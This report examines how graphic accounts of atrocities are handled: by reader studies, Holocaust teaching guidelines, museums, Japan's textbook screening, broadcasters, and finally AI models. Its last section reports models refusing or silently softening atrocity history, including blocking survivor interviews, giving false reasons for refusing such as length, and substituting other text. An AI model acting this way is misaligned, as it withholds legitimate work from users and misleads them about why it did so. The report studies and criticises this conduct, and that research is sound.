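These findings concern jokes, videos, music and anecdotes as well as injuries, and they are a reason to leave out a detail only if it is irrelevant. Suppose a student asks why arrests within the Khmer Rouge kept spreading. At S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh, interrogators tortured prisoners until they named supposed accomplices, and the regime then arrested many of those people. The torture belongs in the answer because it helps explain the arrests. A description of the instruments would probably distract this student, but it would be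 relevant to someone who asked what the prisoners went through.

Vivid material, even when relevant, can make other facts harder to remember. In a 1991 study, Sven-Åke Christianson and Elizabeth Loftus showed people slides in which a woman either rode a bicycle or lay injured beside it. Those who saw the injury remembered the woman better but a car in the background less well. If prose works similarly, a student who reads about a killing in detail may remember the victim's wounds and forget who gave the order. An assistant could guard against this by stating the cause before describing the killing.

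### Whether vividness makes people care

Holman and her colleagues found no rigorous evidence that graphic images lead people to help, although a common defense of graphic accounts is that people must see or read about suffering before they will act. They did find some evidence that graphic footage may increase anger, disgust and the wish for government action, including an experiment that showed students scenes of a mass execution by the Islamic State. However, the experiments used small groups of students, and a wish for action can mean support for retaliation as easily as concern for victims. Both sides in the war between Israel and Hamas have circulated graphic footage to win support for their own actions.

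Footage can also matter as evidence. The video of George Floyd's murder in 2020 helped convict a police officer and contributed to protests across the United States. It shows very little blood, and much of its force came from showing exactly what the officer did and for how long. In this way it is closer to an account that documents specific facts than to one that elaborates on sensory detail.

Stories about one person are often thought to move readers more than statistics do, but the evidence for this has weakened. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, participants could give some of the five dollars they had earned to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of people. Those who read both gave $1.43. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and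 Thomas Feeley combined 41 comparisons of this kind and found a very small average effect, a correlation of 0.05. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023, they found no effect.

Real events sometimes produce much larger responses. In 2015, newspapers published a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned. The photograph shows no wound, but the number of daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for refugees rose about a hundredfold within a week of its publication, then fell over the following weeks. There was no control group, and other news about refugees appeared at the same time, so the photograph may not account for the whole increase.

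Rokia's story contained no graphic detail either, so an assistant that wants readers to understand victims as people has no good experimental reason to describe their injuries more closely. A name, an occupation or a few of the person's own words may help just as much, though even these may not change what readers do. Someone who asks what happened in a massacre usually wants an answer rather than encouragement to donate, so an accurate account is worth giving even if it doesn't change behavior.

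### Children

Evidence about children is thinner and again comes mostly from studies of what they saw on screens. Holman and her colleagues cite a study of London schoolchildren who saw the attacks of September 11, 2001 only on television. Six months later, some still reported intrusive images and difficulty coping with daily life. *The repercussions of watching scenes of the escalating conflict in Gaza strip*, a study of adolescents in a neighboring country, found that about half were anxious and two-thirds depressed, with worse symptoms among those who watched more. It measured viewing and symptoms only once, so anxious teenagers may simply have watched more, and living near a war may also have contributed to their symptoms.

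Age probably affects what frightens a child as well as how much. Joanne Cantor's research on television and film found that younger children tend to fear things that look frightening, while older ones are more troubled by dangers that could really happen. If this is also true of text, a ten-year-old who reads a sentence about soldiers killing families, even one without graphic detail, may worry mainly about whether soldiers could come to their own town. Leaving out graphic detail wouldn't ease that worry, but explaining where and when the killings took place might.

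None of this identifies an age at which documented details of atrocities become safe to read. Age settings in AI products are therefore based more on caution than on measurements of how children react to written history. The caution is reasonable because a young child may not be able to predict what a question will bring up, and a parent or teacher can ask for more detail.

### Trauma survivors

In the study by Kimble and his colleagues, students who had experienced an assault reported about as much distress after the passages as other students did, although people often assume that survivors will react worst to a passage resembling what happened to them. They reported slightly more symptoms connected with the reading, mainly of being on edge. Students whose answers suggested post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were more distressed at all three times, but their PTSD symptoms had not worsened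 after two weeks. Only 24 of these students remained in that last comparison, too few to rule out harm to some of them.

Warnings don't seem to help survivors either. *Helping or Harming?* randomly assigned 451 trauma survivors to read passages from world literature with or without warnings. It found no benefit from the warnings, even for people with probable PTSD or those whose own trauma matched the passage. The warnings also seemed to strengthen survivors' view of their trauma as central to their identity.

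A torture survivor reading about the method used on them is in a different position from most of these participants, so the results may not apply. Some PTSD treatments ask patients to recall the event repeatedly and in detail, but a therapist controls the pace and can respond when a patient struggles. An assistant has no comparable training or relationship with the person, so it shouldn't present a graphic account as therapeutic.

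An AI assistant also has little reason to refuse survivors as a group. Many have practical reasons to ask, such as preparing an asylum claim or finding out what happened to others in the same prison. If a user mentions having been tortured, the assistant can answer the question plainly and let the user decide whether to read further description. Treating every survivor as too fragile for the facts would be condescending, and the evidence from readers doesn't support it.

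### Accounts written by AI

Kimble's students read a published novel, and the Boston respondents followed journalists' coverage. An AI assistant's account could affect people differently. It may be less moving than Morrison's prose, or more disturbing because it answers the reader's own question and can continue as long as they keep asking. In their 2024 review, Holman and her colleagues ask whether people respond to AI-generated images as they do to real ones, and the same question applies to text.

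The Boston findings are most relevant to a user who returns to the same atrocity for hours, day after day. Such a user may be writing a thesis or caught in the cycle of worry and searching that Thompson and her colleagues describe. The assistant can't tell which from the number of questions alone, but a remark about losing sleep might suggest the cycle. The assistant could then suggest a break and still answer the next question.

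## How museums, schools and broadcasters set limits

Museums, schools and broadcasters have to decide how graphic to be before better experiments are available. Their rules come mostly from professional experience and mostly concern pictures, though several also cover words. People have argued over these rules for decades, sometimes in court, and designers of AI assistants can learn from those disputes where a standard that sounds sensible causes problems.

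### Advice to teachers

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Guidelines for Teaching About the Holocaust* tells teachers to use graphic material "judiciously and only to the extent necessary to achieve the lesson objective". Because the limit depends on the objective and not only on the teacher's taste, teachers have to know what the lesson is for before they pick a photograph. The museum also asks them to avoid images and texts that exploit students' emotional vulnerability or might seem disrespectful to the victims.

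An older version of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Guidelines for teaching about the Holocaust* told teachers not to skip any suggested topic because the images were too graphic, but to teach it another way. The current text gives the same advice a little more gently. A teacher who can't show film of a mass shooting could have the class read a diary entry about it or study a map of the killing sites. The Georgia Commission on the Holocaust's *Guidelines for Teaching About the Holocaust* keep the older wording, and the state commission bases its programs on them.

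The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which brings together governments and experts from more than 30 countries, is stricter about pictures. Its *Recommendations for Teaching and Learning about the Holocaust* (2019) advises that the subject "can be taught effectively without using graphic photographs or film footage". IHRA argues that images chosen to shock degrade the victims and can reinforce a stereotype of Jews as victims. But it recommends survivor testimony, so a class that never sees a photograph of a corpse may still read a survivor's description of one. *Trauma Informed Teaching and the Holocaust*, from the Azrieli Foundation, a Canadian publisher of survivors' memoirs, warns teachers about graphic anecdotes as well as pictures.

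For younger children, IHRA suggests stories about individual victims, escape and rescue. But the US Holocaust Memorial Museum points out that only a small fraction of non-Jews under Nazi occupation helped to rescue Jews, so too many stories of heroism make the history inaccurate. A ten-year-old who reads only rescue stories can come away with a false picture even if each story is true. An assistant answering that child could tell a rescue story and add that most Jews found nobody to hide them.

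Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and museum, holds in *The Human Being as the Center* that people of all ages can confront the Holocaust at an appropriate level. It introduces the subject in stages. According to the Lookstein Center's *Teaching the Holocaust* (2009), however, the educator Samuel Totten finds the full subject too overwhelming for young children, and preparatory lessons about tolerance and loss too vague to count as learning about the Holocaust.

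Jewish Interactive (2015), whose staff took a course at Yad Vashem, credits Yad Vashem with the principle of "safely in, safely out". The Holocaust Centre of New Zealand's *Teaching the Holocaust* explains that this means focusing on people's stories and avoiding "the numbers, the gore" and shock. Avoiding the gore makes sense for a school class, but avoiding the numbers seems a mistake, since students also need to know how many people the Nazis killed. The Washington museum's advice to translate statistics into people is better because it keeps both the numbers and the stories.

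According to the Lookstein Center article, Yad Vashem also distinguishes between the historian, who has to stay true to the facts, and the educator, who has to find meaning in them for students. People ask an assistant to do both, often without indicating which they want. But someone who asks how the Nazis killed people in gas vans is asking for the facts, even at fourteen, and a lesson about tolerance wouldn't answer the question.

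Facing History & Ourselves, an American nonprofit that produces teaching materials, prepares students for difficult units with a "contracting" exercise, in which they agree on rules for discussion beforehand. The Azrieli Foundation recommends this exercise, and PBS's *10 Tips for Teaching About the Holocaust With Confidence* refers teachers to a Facing History lesson on preparing for difficult conversations. PBS also suggests thinking ahead about students who may not be emotionally ready.

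The guidance differs more on role play. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum calls simulations of the Holocaust "pedagogically unsound" even after careful preparation, because students may come away believing they know what it was like to suffer. IHRA advises caution but accepts roles that observe events from outside, such as a journalist from a neutral country, if the class discusses the exercise afterwards. This difference matters for language models, which can play any part on request. Under IHRA's approach, an assistant could play a Swedish reporter in 1943 but probably not a camp guard, while the museum would advise a teacher against both.

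### How museums let visitors choose

Museums can set limits through the design of their exhibits. When the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum opened in Washington in 1993, it put its worst film footage behind barriers. *Viewing the Unthinkable* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) says the barriers were four feet high and kept visitors from coming upon the footage unawares. Time reported that they were about five feet high and hid images too disturbing for children.

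A barrier of this kind uses height as a stand-in for age, so a tall ten-year-old can see over it and an adult in a wheelchair may not be able to. The age classifiers that AI companies use make similar mistakes, though a child at the museum usually has a parent nearby who can lift them up or lead them away. People who choose to look also don't necessarily do so solemnly. The Los Angeles Times critic saw two visitors elbow each other for a better view of atrocity newsreels and then start shouting.

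The museum gave visitors no choice about the first image. The elevator doors opened on a huge photograph of American soldiers inspecting a pile of charred corpses, which every visitor saw before reading any of the history. The critic thought the museum wanted to make clear from the start how the story would end. That is a reasonable purpose, but it conflicts with the idea behind the barriers. An assistant that began every answer about the Holocaust with the most horrifying fact would be doing the same thing, and a student who had asked about the Nuremberg Laws would reasonably find that strange.

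The Imperial War Museum in London took a different approach in the new Holocaust galleries it opened in October 2021. It shows photographs from the death camps at the size of the original prints, most of which are small enough to fit in a pocket. Visitors have to step closer to see what a picture shows. According to the Museums Association's *Rethinking the Holocaust displays at the Imperial War Museum* (2022), this lets them decide how much detail to see without the museum hiding the photographs.

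The small print seems a better model for a written answer than the barrier, because every visitor can see from it that the evidence exists and no one has to guess a visitor's age. An assistant could likewise state what happened and mention that survivors left detailed accounts, which the reader can then ask for.

The London curators also replaced piles of artifacts with small objects that had belonged to individuals, built no models of the camps, and filmed the killing sites as they look today. The Washington museum, by contrast, filled a room with 4,000 shoes from Majdanek. Displays like these can convey the scale of the killing or present victims as individuals without pictures of injuries.

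Visitors may react strongly to such objects. In a study described in Museum magazine's *Reading the Room* (2025), more than 50 adults went through 19 zones of the Washington exhibition wearing wristbands that measured electrical changes in the skin, a sign of stress or emotional arousal. Readings rose at a display about racial pseudoscience, a rail car, a model of Auschwitz and the shoes, and fell immediately afterwards. The wristbands couldn't distinguish horror from fascination, and the study didn't compare the exhibition with a less graphic one. Still, the shoes and the rail car show no wounds, so the readings fit the view that people can find an account powerful without graphic detail.

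The researchers recommend alternating intense rooms with calmer ones and giving visitors somewhere to sit, though they did not test whether this helps people learn. They insist that paying attention to trauma "doesn't mean softening content". The equivalent in a written answer would be to space out the worst facts, or pause after them, without changing them.

Holocaust museums differ in how strictly they limit children's access. Yad Vashem's history museum does not admit children under ten, according to a notice on Yad Vashem's *Using Photographs to Teach about the Holocaust*, although its educators believe that people of all ages can approach the subject. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington only recommends an age for its main exhibition, which its *Permanent Exhibition* gives as 11 and up. It also has a separate exhibition for children aged eight and over, which follows a fictional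 boy, Daniel, from a middle-class German home to a ghetto and then to Auschwitz. The museum's *Remember the Children* describes this exhibition as "explicit without being graphic", a description that also fits level 2 on this reference's scale well.

### Saburo Ienaga and Japan's textbook screening

Since 1948, private publishers in Japan have written school textbooks and the Ministry of Education has screened them. The historian Saburo Ienaga, who wrote a high school textbook, challenged the screening in three lawsuits. According to *Ienaga Textbook Screening Lawsuits, 1965-1997*, he filed the first in 1965, won in part in 1974, lost on appeal in 1986 and lost again in the Supreme Court in 1993. In his second suit, a Tokyo court held in 1970 that the ministry's screening amounted to censorship, but higher courts did not let that ruling stand.

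His third suit, from 1984, concerned the ministry's handling of his passages on Japanese military violence and other subjects. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning whether or not a Minister of Education's opinions for improvement* (1997) records the wording at each stage.

Ienaga wrote in a footnote that immediately after occupying Nanjing in 1937, "Japanese troops killed a great number of Chinese soldiers and citizens". In the screening for the 1980 fiscal year, the ministry objected that readers might think the army had killed them systematically. An official suggested writing that many Chinese "were involved in the turmoil and killed", which did not say who killed them. When Ienaga refused, the official asked him to insert "in the turmoil". He finally wrote that the troops had taken Nanjing "in a state of excitement" after fierce battles and killed a great number of people.

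In 1983 he proposed several additions. One said that Japanese troops fighting guerrillas, mainly in North China, had killed inhabitants, burned villages and sexually assaulted women. The ministry accepted the references to killing and burning but told him to delete the reference to sexual assault. Its official agreed that the assaults had happened but argued that soldiers had done the same in many wars, so it was wrong to single out the Japanese. The same argument would have applied to the killing and burning.

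Another addition described Unit 731, a Japanese germ-warfare unit near Harbin that captured thousands of people, mainly Chinese, and killed them in experiments. The ministry demanded that Ienaga delete the whole passage because no reliable academic study had appeared and it was too early to put the subject in a textbook. He complied and then sued.

By 1993 the Tokyo High Court had found the ministry's demands about Nanjing unlawful. The Independent mentions two such demands, one about the massacre and one about rapes by soldiers. The Supreme Court gave its own judgment on August 29, 1997:

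- On Unit 731 it ruled for Ienaga, by three votes to two according to the American Historical Association (1997). Publishers had issued 36 works on the unit by the time of the screening, and the court found no sign that any scholar denied its existence.
- On the assaults in North China it ruled for the ministry, because no dominant academic view held that soldiers there had committed such assaults with distinctive frequency or cruelty.
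- On Nanjing it left the High Court's finding in place.
- It upheld the screening system as constitutional.

The court awarded Ienaga 400,000 yen and made him pay three quarters of the costs. He won on four of the dozens of changes he had contested, by The Independent's count. In a second article for the American Historical Association (1997), the historian Masao Nishikawa argues that the case mattered most because it kept historians alert for thirty years to the question of who controls education. Tawara's *The Abe Government and the 2014 Screening of Japanese Junior High School History Textbooks* documents that the ministry has kept screening accounts of Nanjing and of the women whom the wartime military forced into prostitution.

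Ienaga's sentences named acts and victims without graphic detail, and the ministry objected to them on grounds of scholarship, selection and emphasis. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much gore belongs in a textbook, but it shows that someone can soften an account of an atrocity while talking only about balance. An AI model may also soften an account with a sentence like "many died in the chaos that followed", which obscures who killed whom. A reviewer might miss this because the wording isn't squeamish.

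On Unit 731, the court asked what scholars accepted at the time and did not require every detail to be settled. That test is useful for an AI assistant too, which can apply it to a single sentence. The court's reasoning about North China is less convincing. The court wanted evidence that the assaults were unusual before it would require that a textbook be allowed to mention them, but a reader who asks what soldiers did to a village wants to know about common crimes too.

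### *Maus* and violence as a ground for removal

In January 2022, the school board of McMinn County, Tennessee, voted 10–0 to remove Art Spiegelman's *Maus* from the eighth-grade curriculum, citing profanity, nudity, violence and suicide. The book is a comic about how Spiegelman's father survived Auschwitz, with Jews drawn as mice and Germans as cats. One board member complained that it shows hangings and the killing of children. A former history teacher on the district's staff replied that there is nothing pretty about the Holocaust.

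The board said it still wanted students to learn about the Holocaust and had asked for other works suited to their age. So it could claim to be following the Washington museum's advice to change the approach and keep the topic. But it may not have applied that advice well, because Spiegelman's drawings already change the approach by using animal heads to put some distance between the reader and the killing. Hangings and murdered children are also hard to treat as excess in a book about Auschwitz. Objecting to them comes close to objecting to the event rather than to how the book describes it.

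Tennessee went further in 2024, when legislators amended the state's school library law to bar material that contains "excess violence" even in part. State law defines the phrase as violence so graphic or bloody that it exceeds common limits of "custom and candor", or violence for its own sake. The second part of this definition resembles the purpose test, but the first applies regardless of purpose. Because part of a book is enough to break the rule, a librarian can't defend a graphic page by citing the rest of the book. A safety filter that scores an answer sentence by sentence has the same defect, because it judges each sentence without the context of the full answer.

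### British broadcasting and film

Ofcom regulates British broadcasters. Its Broadcasting Code protects children mainly through the watershed, which bars television from showing material unsuitable for them before 9 p.m. Until then, broadcasters must limit violence, its after-effects and descriptions of violence, and the context must justify whatever they include. These limits apply even when a presenter describes a massacre without showing pictures.

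For adult audiences, Ofcom requires context to justify potentially offensive material at any hour. Context includes the kind of program, the time, the audience's likely expectations and the effect on people who come across the material unexpectedly. Broadcasters should give viewers information in advance where this would help avoid or reduce offense. They may include methods of suicide only with a good editorial reason, a limit relevant to the concern about procedural detail.

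Ofcom also says that broadcasters who revisit past events involving trauma should try to reduce distress to victims and relatives and, as far as is practicable, tell surviving victims and immediate families about the program beforehand. An AI assistant can't notify families, but it could serve the rule's purpose by giving less detail about a named person's last moments when their family may be alive.

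In its own editorial guidelines, which apply in addition to the code, the BBC has long asked journalists to respect human dignity without sanitizing war, and to have a clear editorial justification for very graphic pictures of atrocity. This sets a lower limit on graphic detail as well as an upper one, which the AI companies' published rules do not. The BBC has also listed the lack of any visible effect on the victim among the things that make violence more troubling. A battle scene in which people fall over and nobody suffers may be less graphic than a truthful one but give a worse impression of what violence is.

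The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which rates cinema films, considers a film's context, including its historical setting, apparent intention and any special merits. It normally permits only mild violence at PG, a rating for general viewing, but will accept moderate violence "without detail" if a context such as history justifies it. At 15, violence may be strong but should not dwell on pain or injury.

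At PG, a historical setting therefore lets a film include more serious violence but not show it in more detail. This is close to the distinction between an event and its description, and would be a workable default for an assistant that writes for children. The assistant could write about any event in history but would keep the level of detail low.

### *Schindler's List* in the cinema and on television

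Steven Spielberg's *Schindler's List* (1993) shows the SS clearing the Kraków ghetto, a camp commandant shooting prisoners from his balcony, and naked prisoners running past doctors who select some of them for death. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rated it 15 for its British release in 1994.

The BBFC's present criteria suggest why the film is a 15. The shootings are too sudden and bloody for a 12, which should not emphasize injuries or blood. An 18 would be hard to defend because the camera seldom lingers on anyone's pain. A 12 would let more schoolchildren see the film, but its seriousness doesn't make a shot to the head easier for a twelve-year-old to watch. The BBFC sets its limits by age alone, and they bind cinemas and shops but not schools, so a teacher who knows the pupils can show a 15 to younger ones, preferably with their parents' consent.

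The American network NBC broadcast the film almost uncut at 7:30 p.m. on Sunday, February 23, 1997, without commercials and rated for mature audiences. About 65 million people watched. Tom Coburn, a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, accused the network of taking television to a new low with nudity, violence and profanity. Members of both parties criticized him, and he apologized. He then said he did not object to the broadcast but thought it should have started later, because many children would still be watching without their parents.

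The second version of Coburn's complaint was a reasonable argument about scheduling. A British channel would almost certainly have had to wait until 9 p.m., and NBC could have met the complaint by choosing a later hour, without cuts. His first version mistook the nudity for indecency. The scene with the doctors shows how the SS humiliated people before deciding whether to kill them, and a cut would have removed that.

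### Shared rules and disagreements

These institutions follow roughly the same five rules, though they apply them differently.

| Shared rule | Where practice differs |
|---|---|
| Start from the purpose | The BBFC considers the whole film, while Tennessee's law can exclude a book because of one part. |
| Know the audience | Yad Vashem's museum turns away children under ten, while the Washington museum only gives a recommended age. |
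| Warn people | The Washington museum put barriers around its worst footage but a photograph of corpses at the entrance. |
| Let people choose | Museum visitors can walk past a photograph, while pupils mostly see what a teacher has picked. |
| Change the method before dropping the topic | IHRA thinks teachers can do without graphic images, while the Washington museum accepts them where a lesson needs them. |

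Some of these differences have good explanations. A museum for the general public can't prepare each visitor, and a school can't let thirteen-year-olds leave whenever they like. The disagreement over single passages is harder to explain. If purpose matters, librarians have to consider a passage's context, but the Tennessee law directs them not to.

### Without a teacher, a schedule or a view of the reader

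Like a broadcaster, an assistant can't see its audience. But a broadcaster sends the same pictures to everyone, including people who tuned in for something else, and much of Ofcom's code exists to protect those people. A person who asks an assistant what happened at Nanjing has chosen the subject, so most of the case for a written equivalent of the watershed doesn't apply. It still applies when violence comes up in an answer about something else, such as a recipe or a train journey.

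Starting from the purpose works at least as well in a chat. The purpose is the user's and often goes unstated, but the assistant can usually infer enough of it from the question. A user who asks "When was the Nanjing massacre?" needs the date and a brief description of what happened, while one who asks "What did the soldiers do?" needs to be told about the killings and the rapes.

Knowing the audience works much less well for an assistant, which often has only an age estimate or a few remarks to go on. The developer of a homework app for ten-year-olds can tell the assistant roughly what a primary school teacher would know about the pupils. A general-purpose assistant doesn't get this information, so it needs a default level of detail that a fairly wide range of readers can tolerate, much like the Imperial War Museum's use of small prints.

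Warnings work almost as well in an AI assistant as in a museum or broadcast, but experiments have found little benefit from them. Letting people choose how much detail they see improves the most with an assistant, because readers can ask follow-up questions. But unlike a museum visitor, who can see that a photograph is there, a reader doesn't know what an answer has left out, so the assistant has to mention it. A sentence like "Survivors described the killings in detail, and I can summarize what they said" is enough.

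The most useful of the five rules may be to change the method before dropping the topic, because it gives a model an alternative to refusing. When there is reason not to describe a killing in detail, the model can state the act plainly, quote a short piece of testimony, or explain what the perpetrators wanted.

An AI assistant cannot follow up the way a teacher does after a lesson. Teachers can notice that a student has gone quiet, and IHRA expects them to talk with the class after any role play, but an assistant sees only what the user types. The "safely out" principle also suits a unit of several weeks better than a two-paragraph reply. A model that ended every account of a massacre with rescue or recovery would comfort readers by distorting the history.

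Another advantage of these institutions is that outsiders can often check their decisions. Ienaga could sue because he had his own draft, the ministry's objections and the official's suggested wording. He took more than a decade to win the point about Unit 731, and in the meantime the screening affected every Japanese history textbook. A widely used AI model could have as much influence on what students read, but it produces no rejected draft. If it writes that many people in Nanjing died in the turmoil, students can't compare that with an earlier version that says soldiers killed them.

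## How AI models refuse, soften and leave out

Outsiders can look for what an AI model softens or leaves out by putting the same question to several models, or by giving a model a text and comparing it with the output. Tests like these have found four kinds of failure. The invented answers below all respond to a user who asks how the Khmer Rouge killed prisoners at Choeung Ek, the execution ground for the S-21 prison.

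| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't discuss acts of violence." |
| Partial refusal | "I can't describe the killings, but Choeung Ek was an execution site and is now a memorial." |
| Unannounced softening | "Many prisoners lost their lives at Choeung Ek in tragic circumstances." |
| Moralizing in place of facts | "Choeung Ek is one of humanity's darkest chapters and reminds us to reject hatred." |

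All of these answers leave out the fact that guards beat most of the prisoners to death with iron bars and farm tools. A user who gets either kind of refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but the other two answers look complete.

Researchers have mostly counted refusals, because software can find them by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry, but". A person can recognize a softened answer only if they know what it should have contained. The best evidence is therefore about open refusal, which is probably now the rarest of the four.

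### Open refusals

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Twenty-five concern historical events, such as the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of Native American nations from the southeastern United States in the 1830s. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused eight of these, or 32 percent, with Meta's original system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), but only one without that prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4 and a small model from the French company Mistral refused none.

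All these models are long out of date, and Meta withdrew the system prompt after criticism from Röttger's team and others. But that hidden instruction raised the same model's refusals from one to eight, and a developer who adds a cautious instruction to a history app today could cause a similar problem without noticing.

The test was also easy to pass. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate, so a model that called the Trail of Tears "a difficult journey for many people" would have passed. Some of the questions hardly involve violence, such as why Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, which a model can explain without describing any deaths.

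AI companies report few needless refusals in their current models. In the June 2026 system card (a report on the company's tests) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic described "very low rates of over-refusal" on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It again found over-refusal rare in Mythos 5.1. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. These statements cover broad groups of requests, so a model could do well overall and still refuse too many questions about torture.

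The outside testing firm Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026). Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity filters block some harmless requests because it prefers a wide margin of safety. A question about Unit 731's germ experiments might trigger a similar biology filter, while a question about the killings at Nanjing probably wouldn't.

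### Repeating an encyclopedia

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested more recent models on much more text. Every two weeks during the summer of 2025, their system, AI Watchman, prompted models to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. On average, GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent.

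Few people ask an assistant to copy out an encyclopedia, so these rates don't show how often the models would refuse a question. They do isolate the models' reaction to the text, because the user has already supplied every fact. In August 2025 GPT-5 refused to repeat the page on capital punishment in Indonesia, citing graphic descriptions of violence. It repeated the general page on capital punishment and the page on the United States. The model should have repeated all three under the rule OpenAI published that October for text a user already has.

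Models often give unreliable reasons for refusing. GPT-4.1 mentioned length in about 70 percent of its refusals. It called the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China too long to repeat, although it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Someone who believed this explanation would shorten the text and try again, even though the model may have refused because of the subject.

Some refusals of atrocity questions come from political restrictions rather than concern about gore. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused about 31 percent of pages on topics that are politically sensitive in China, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5. In Chinese, the topics it refused most often included the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. A user might mistake such a refusal for reluctance to describe violence.

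Refusal rates can also change quickly. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent in two weeks of August 2025, without any announcement from OpenAI. Chance affects refusals too. When Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same page about anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times. One refusal or one good answer to a question about a massacre is therefore weak evidence of a policy.

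### Survivors' accounts as source material

Models may react differently when the violent text is somebody's own story. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether small, free language models could label the main themes in interviews with 21 Black men from the Washington area who had survived gun violence. Human researchers had already labeled the same interviews.

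The interviews averaged about 11,500 words. The team usually cut them into pieces of about a paragraph or less, then asked two Llama models to act as an anthropologist studying survivors' experiences and list the themes in each piece. Across 118 runs with different wordings and ways of cutting the text, the models refused an average of 44 percent of requests, though the rate varied widely. For some of the men interviewed, refusals removed up to 65 percent of what they had said.

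The models most often flagged the descriptions of violence as too graphic. They also refused many passages about sex or race, and almost always refused those containing a racial slur that the men used without contempt. Zhu and colleagues call the result "narrative erasure", which seems a fair description in these men's case. A researcher who relied on this output would have lost much of what the interviews were meant to capture.

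The loss was also hard to see in the results. The best runs still found all 11 main themes the human researchers had identified. But those runs each produced thousands of labels, so some were bound to resemble the right ones. An archive could check its list of themes, find nothing missing and not realize that the model had skipped half of one man's account.

Large models would probably refuse much less often. The two Llama models were tiny by current standards, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Llama has a reputation for caution. A single violent paragraph also gives a model little sign that the text comes from a research interview, while a larger model could process the whole conversation. Zhu's team suggests testing larger models and other model families.

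Small models still matter for this subject. The team ran them on university computers to keep the interviews private. A group that holds statements from torture survivors may not want to send them to an AI company for the same reason, and could end up using a small model, the kind that refused most.

### Filters on violent scripts

A separate program can block an account of torture even if the model would write it. OpenAI offers developers a filter called the moderation endpoint, which scores text for violence, sexual content and other categories. Earlier research suggests that ChatGPT runs both the user's message and the model's answer through it.

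Dai and colleagues describe an audit that tested this filter on television shows. The filter flagged more violence than one would expect from the shows' age ratings. Age ratings are a sensible comparison, although a rating means a show is considered suitable for an audience, not that each line of its script has been approved.

In their own test, they found a similar pattern in nonfiction. The filter flagged 2.4 percent of the Wikipedia pages, and violence accounted for 81.5 percent of the flagged content. The flagged material included descriptions of police dramas, a page on human rights in Turkmenistan and a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. In its account of the filter, OpenAI distinguishes extremely graphic violence from neutral descriptions in context, which it does not consider undesirable. These passages seem to be neutral descriptions.

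Developers decide whether to block a flagged answer. A history app could send flagged answers to a second check that considers the user's question. If its developer deletes them instead, students may lose accurate accounts of massacres that the model had written.

### Partial refusals and silent changes

Röttger's team counted a reply as a partial refusal if it both refused and answered. In one example, Llama 2 called "killing time" at an airport unsafe and then suggested ways to pass the time. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 partially refused about 22 percent of all safe questions but only 4 percent of those about history. Such replies are irritating, but a reader who finishes them may still get the facts.

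More recent models often offer a substitute. GPT-5 sometimes declined to repeat a page and gave a "neutral" summary instead, or offered to repeat the text with the graphic parts removed. Such an offer lets users know what they won't get, and those who want a milder version may welcome it. But calling the summary neutral is odd, because omitting the method of an execution makes an account milder without making it more impartial.

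Models also made less open changes, such as starting to repeat a page and stopping partway, or replacing the text with something else. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it replied that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". Dai and her colleagues left such replies out of their refusal rates. GPT-5's 1.2 percent refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how often it failed to do what the user asked, and part of its improvement over GPT-4.1 may come from a change in how it declines.

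The researchers reasonably worry that newer training methods, which favor a safe partial answer over a refusal, will hide historical atrocities and other unpleasant facts. But their test compared each reply with a text the model was supposed to copy, and ordinary questions have no such text for comparison. A short answer about a massacre may leave out graphic detail because the user only asked for a date.

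### The mother's cut finger

In the clearest example of softening, Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, asked ChatGPT to summarize Holocaust survivors' testimonies and published the results in 2025. He used five testimonies recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut, according to ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can’t Handle Holocaust Stories*. One was by Luisa D., who was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. When Luisa was dying of thirst, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and put the blood on Luisa's lips. ChatGPT's summary left this out.

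The omission matters because the act shows how close the child was to death and what her mother was prepared to do. "They suffered from extreme thirst" is true but conveys neither. The detail would also be hard to call gratuitous, since the survivor chose to tell it and repeating it takes one sentence.

One case shows that this kind of omission can happen and what harm it can do, but not how often it happens. Every summary leaves out most of its source, and a person writing one of the same length might also have dropped the detail. The test would be stronger evidence if several people had first marked the facts that any good summary should keep, and ChatGPT had then summarized the testimony many times.

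Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* quotes Burzlaff's broader conclusion that if AI falters with the most extreme case of human suffering, it will distort subtler histories too. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a model whose training made it cautious about violence in particular might soften only extreme violence and handle a strike or an election well.

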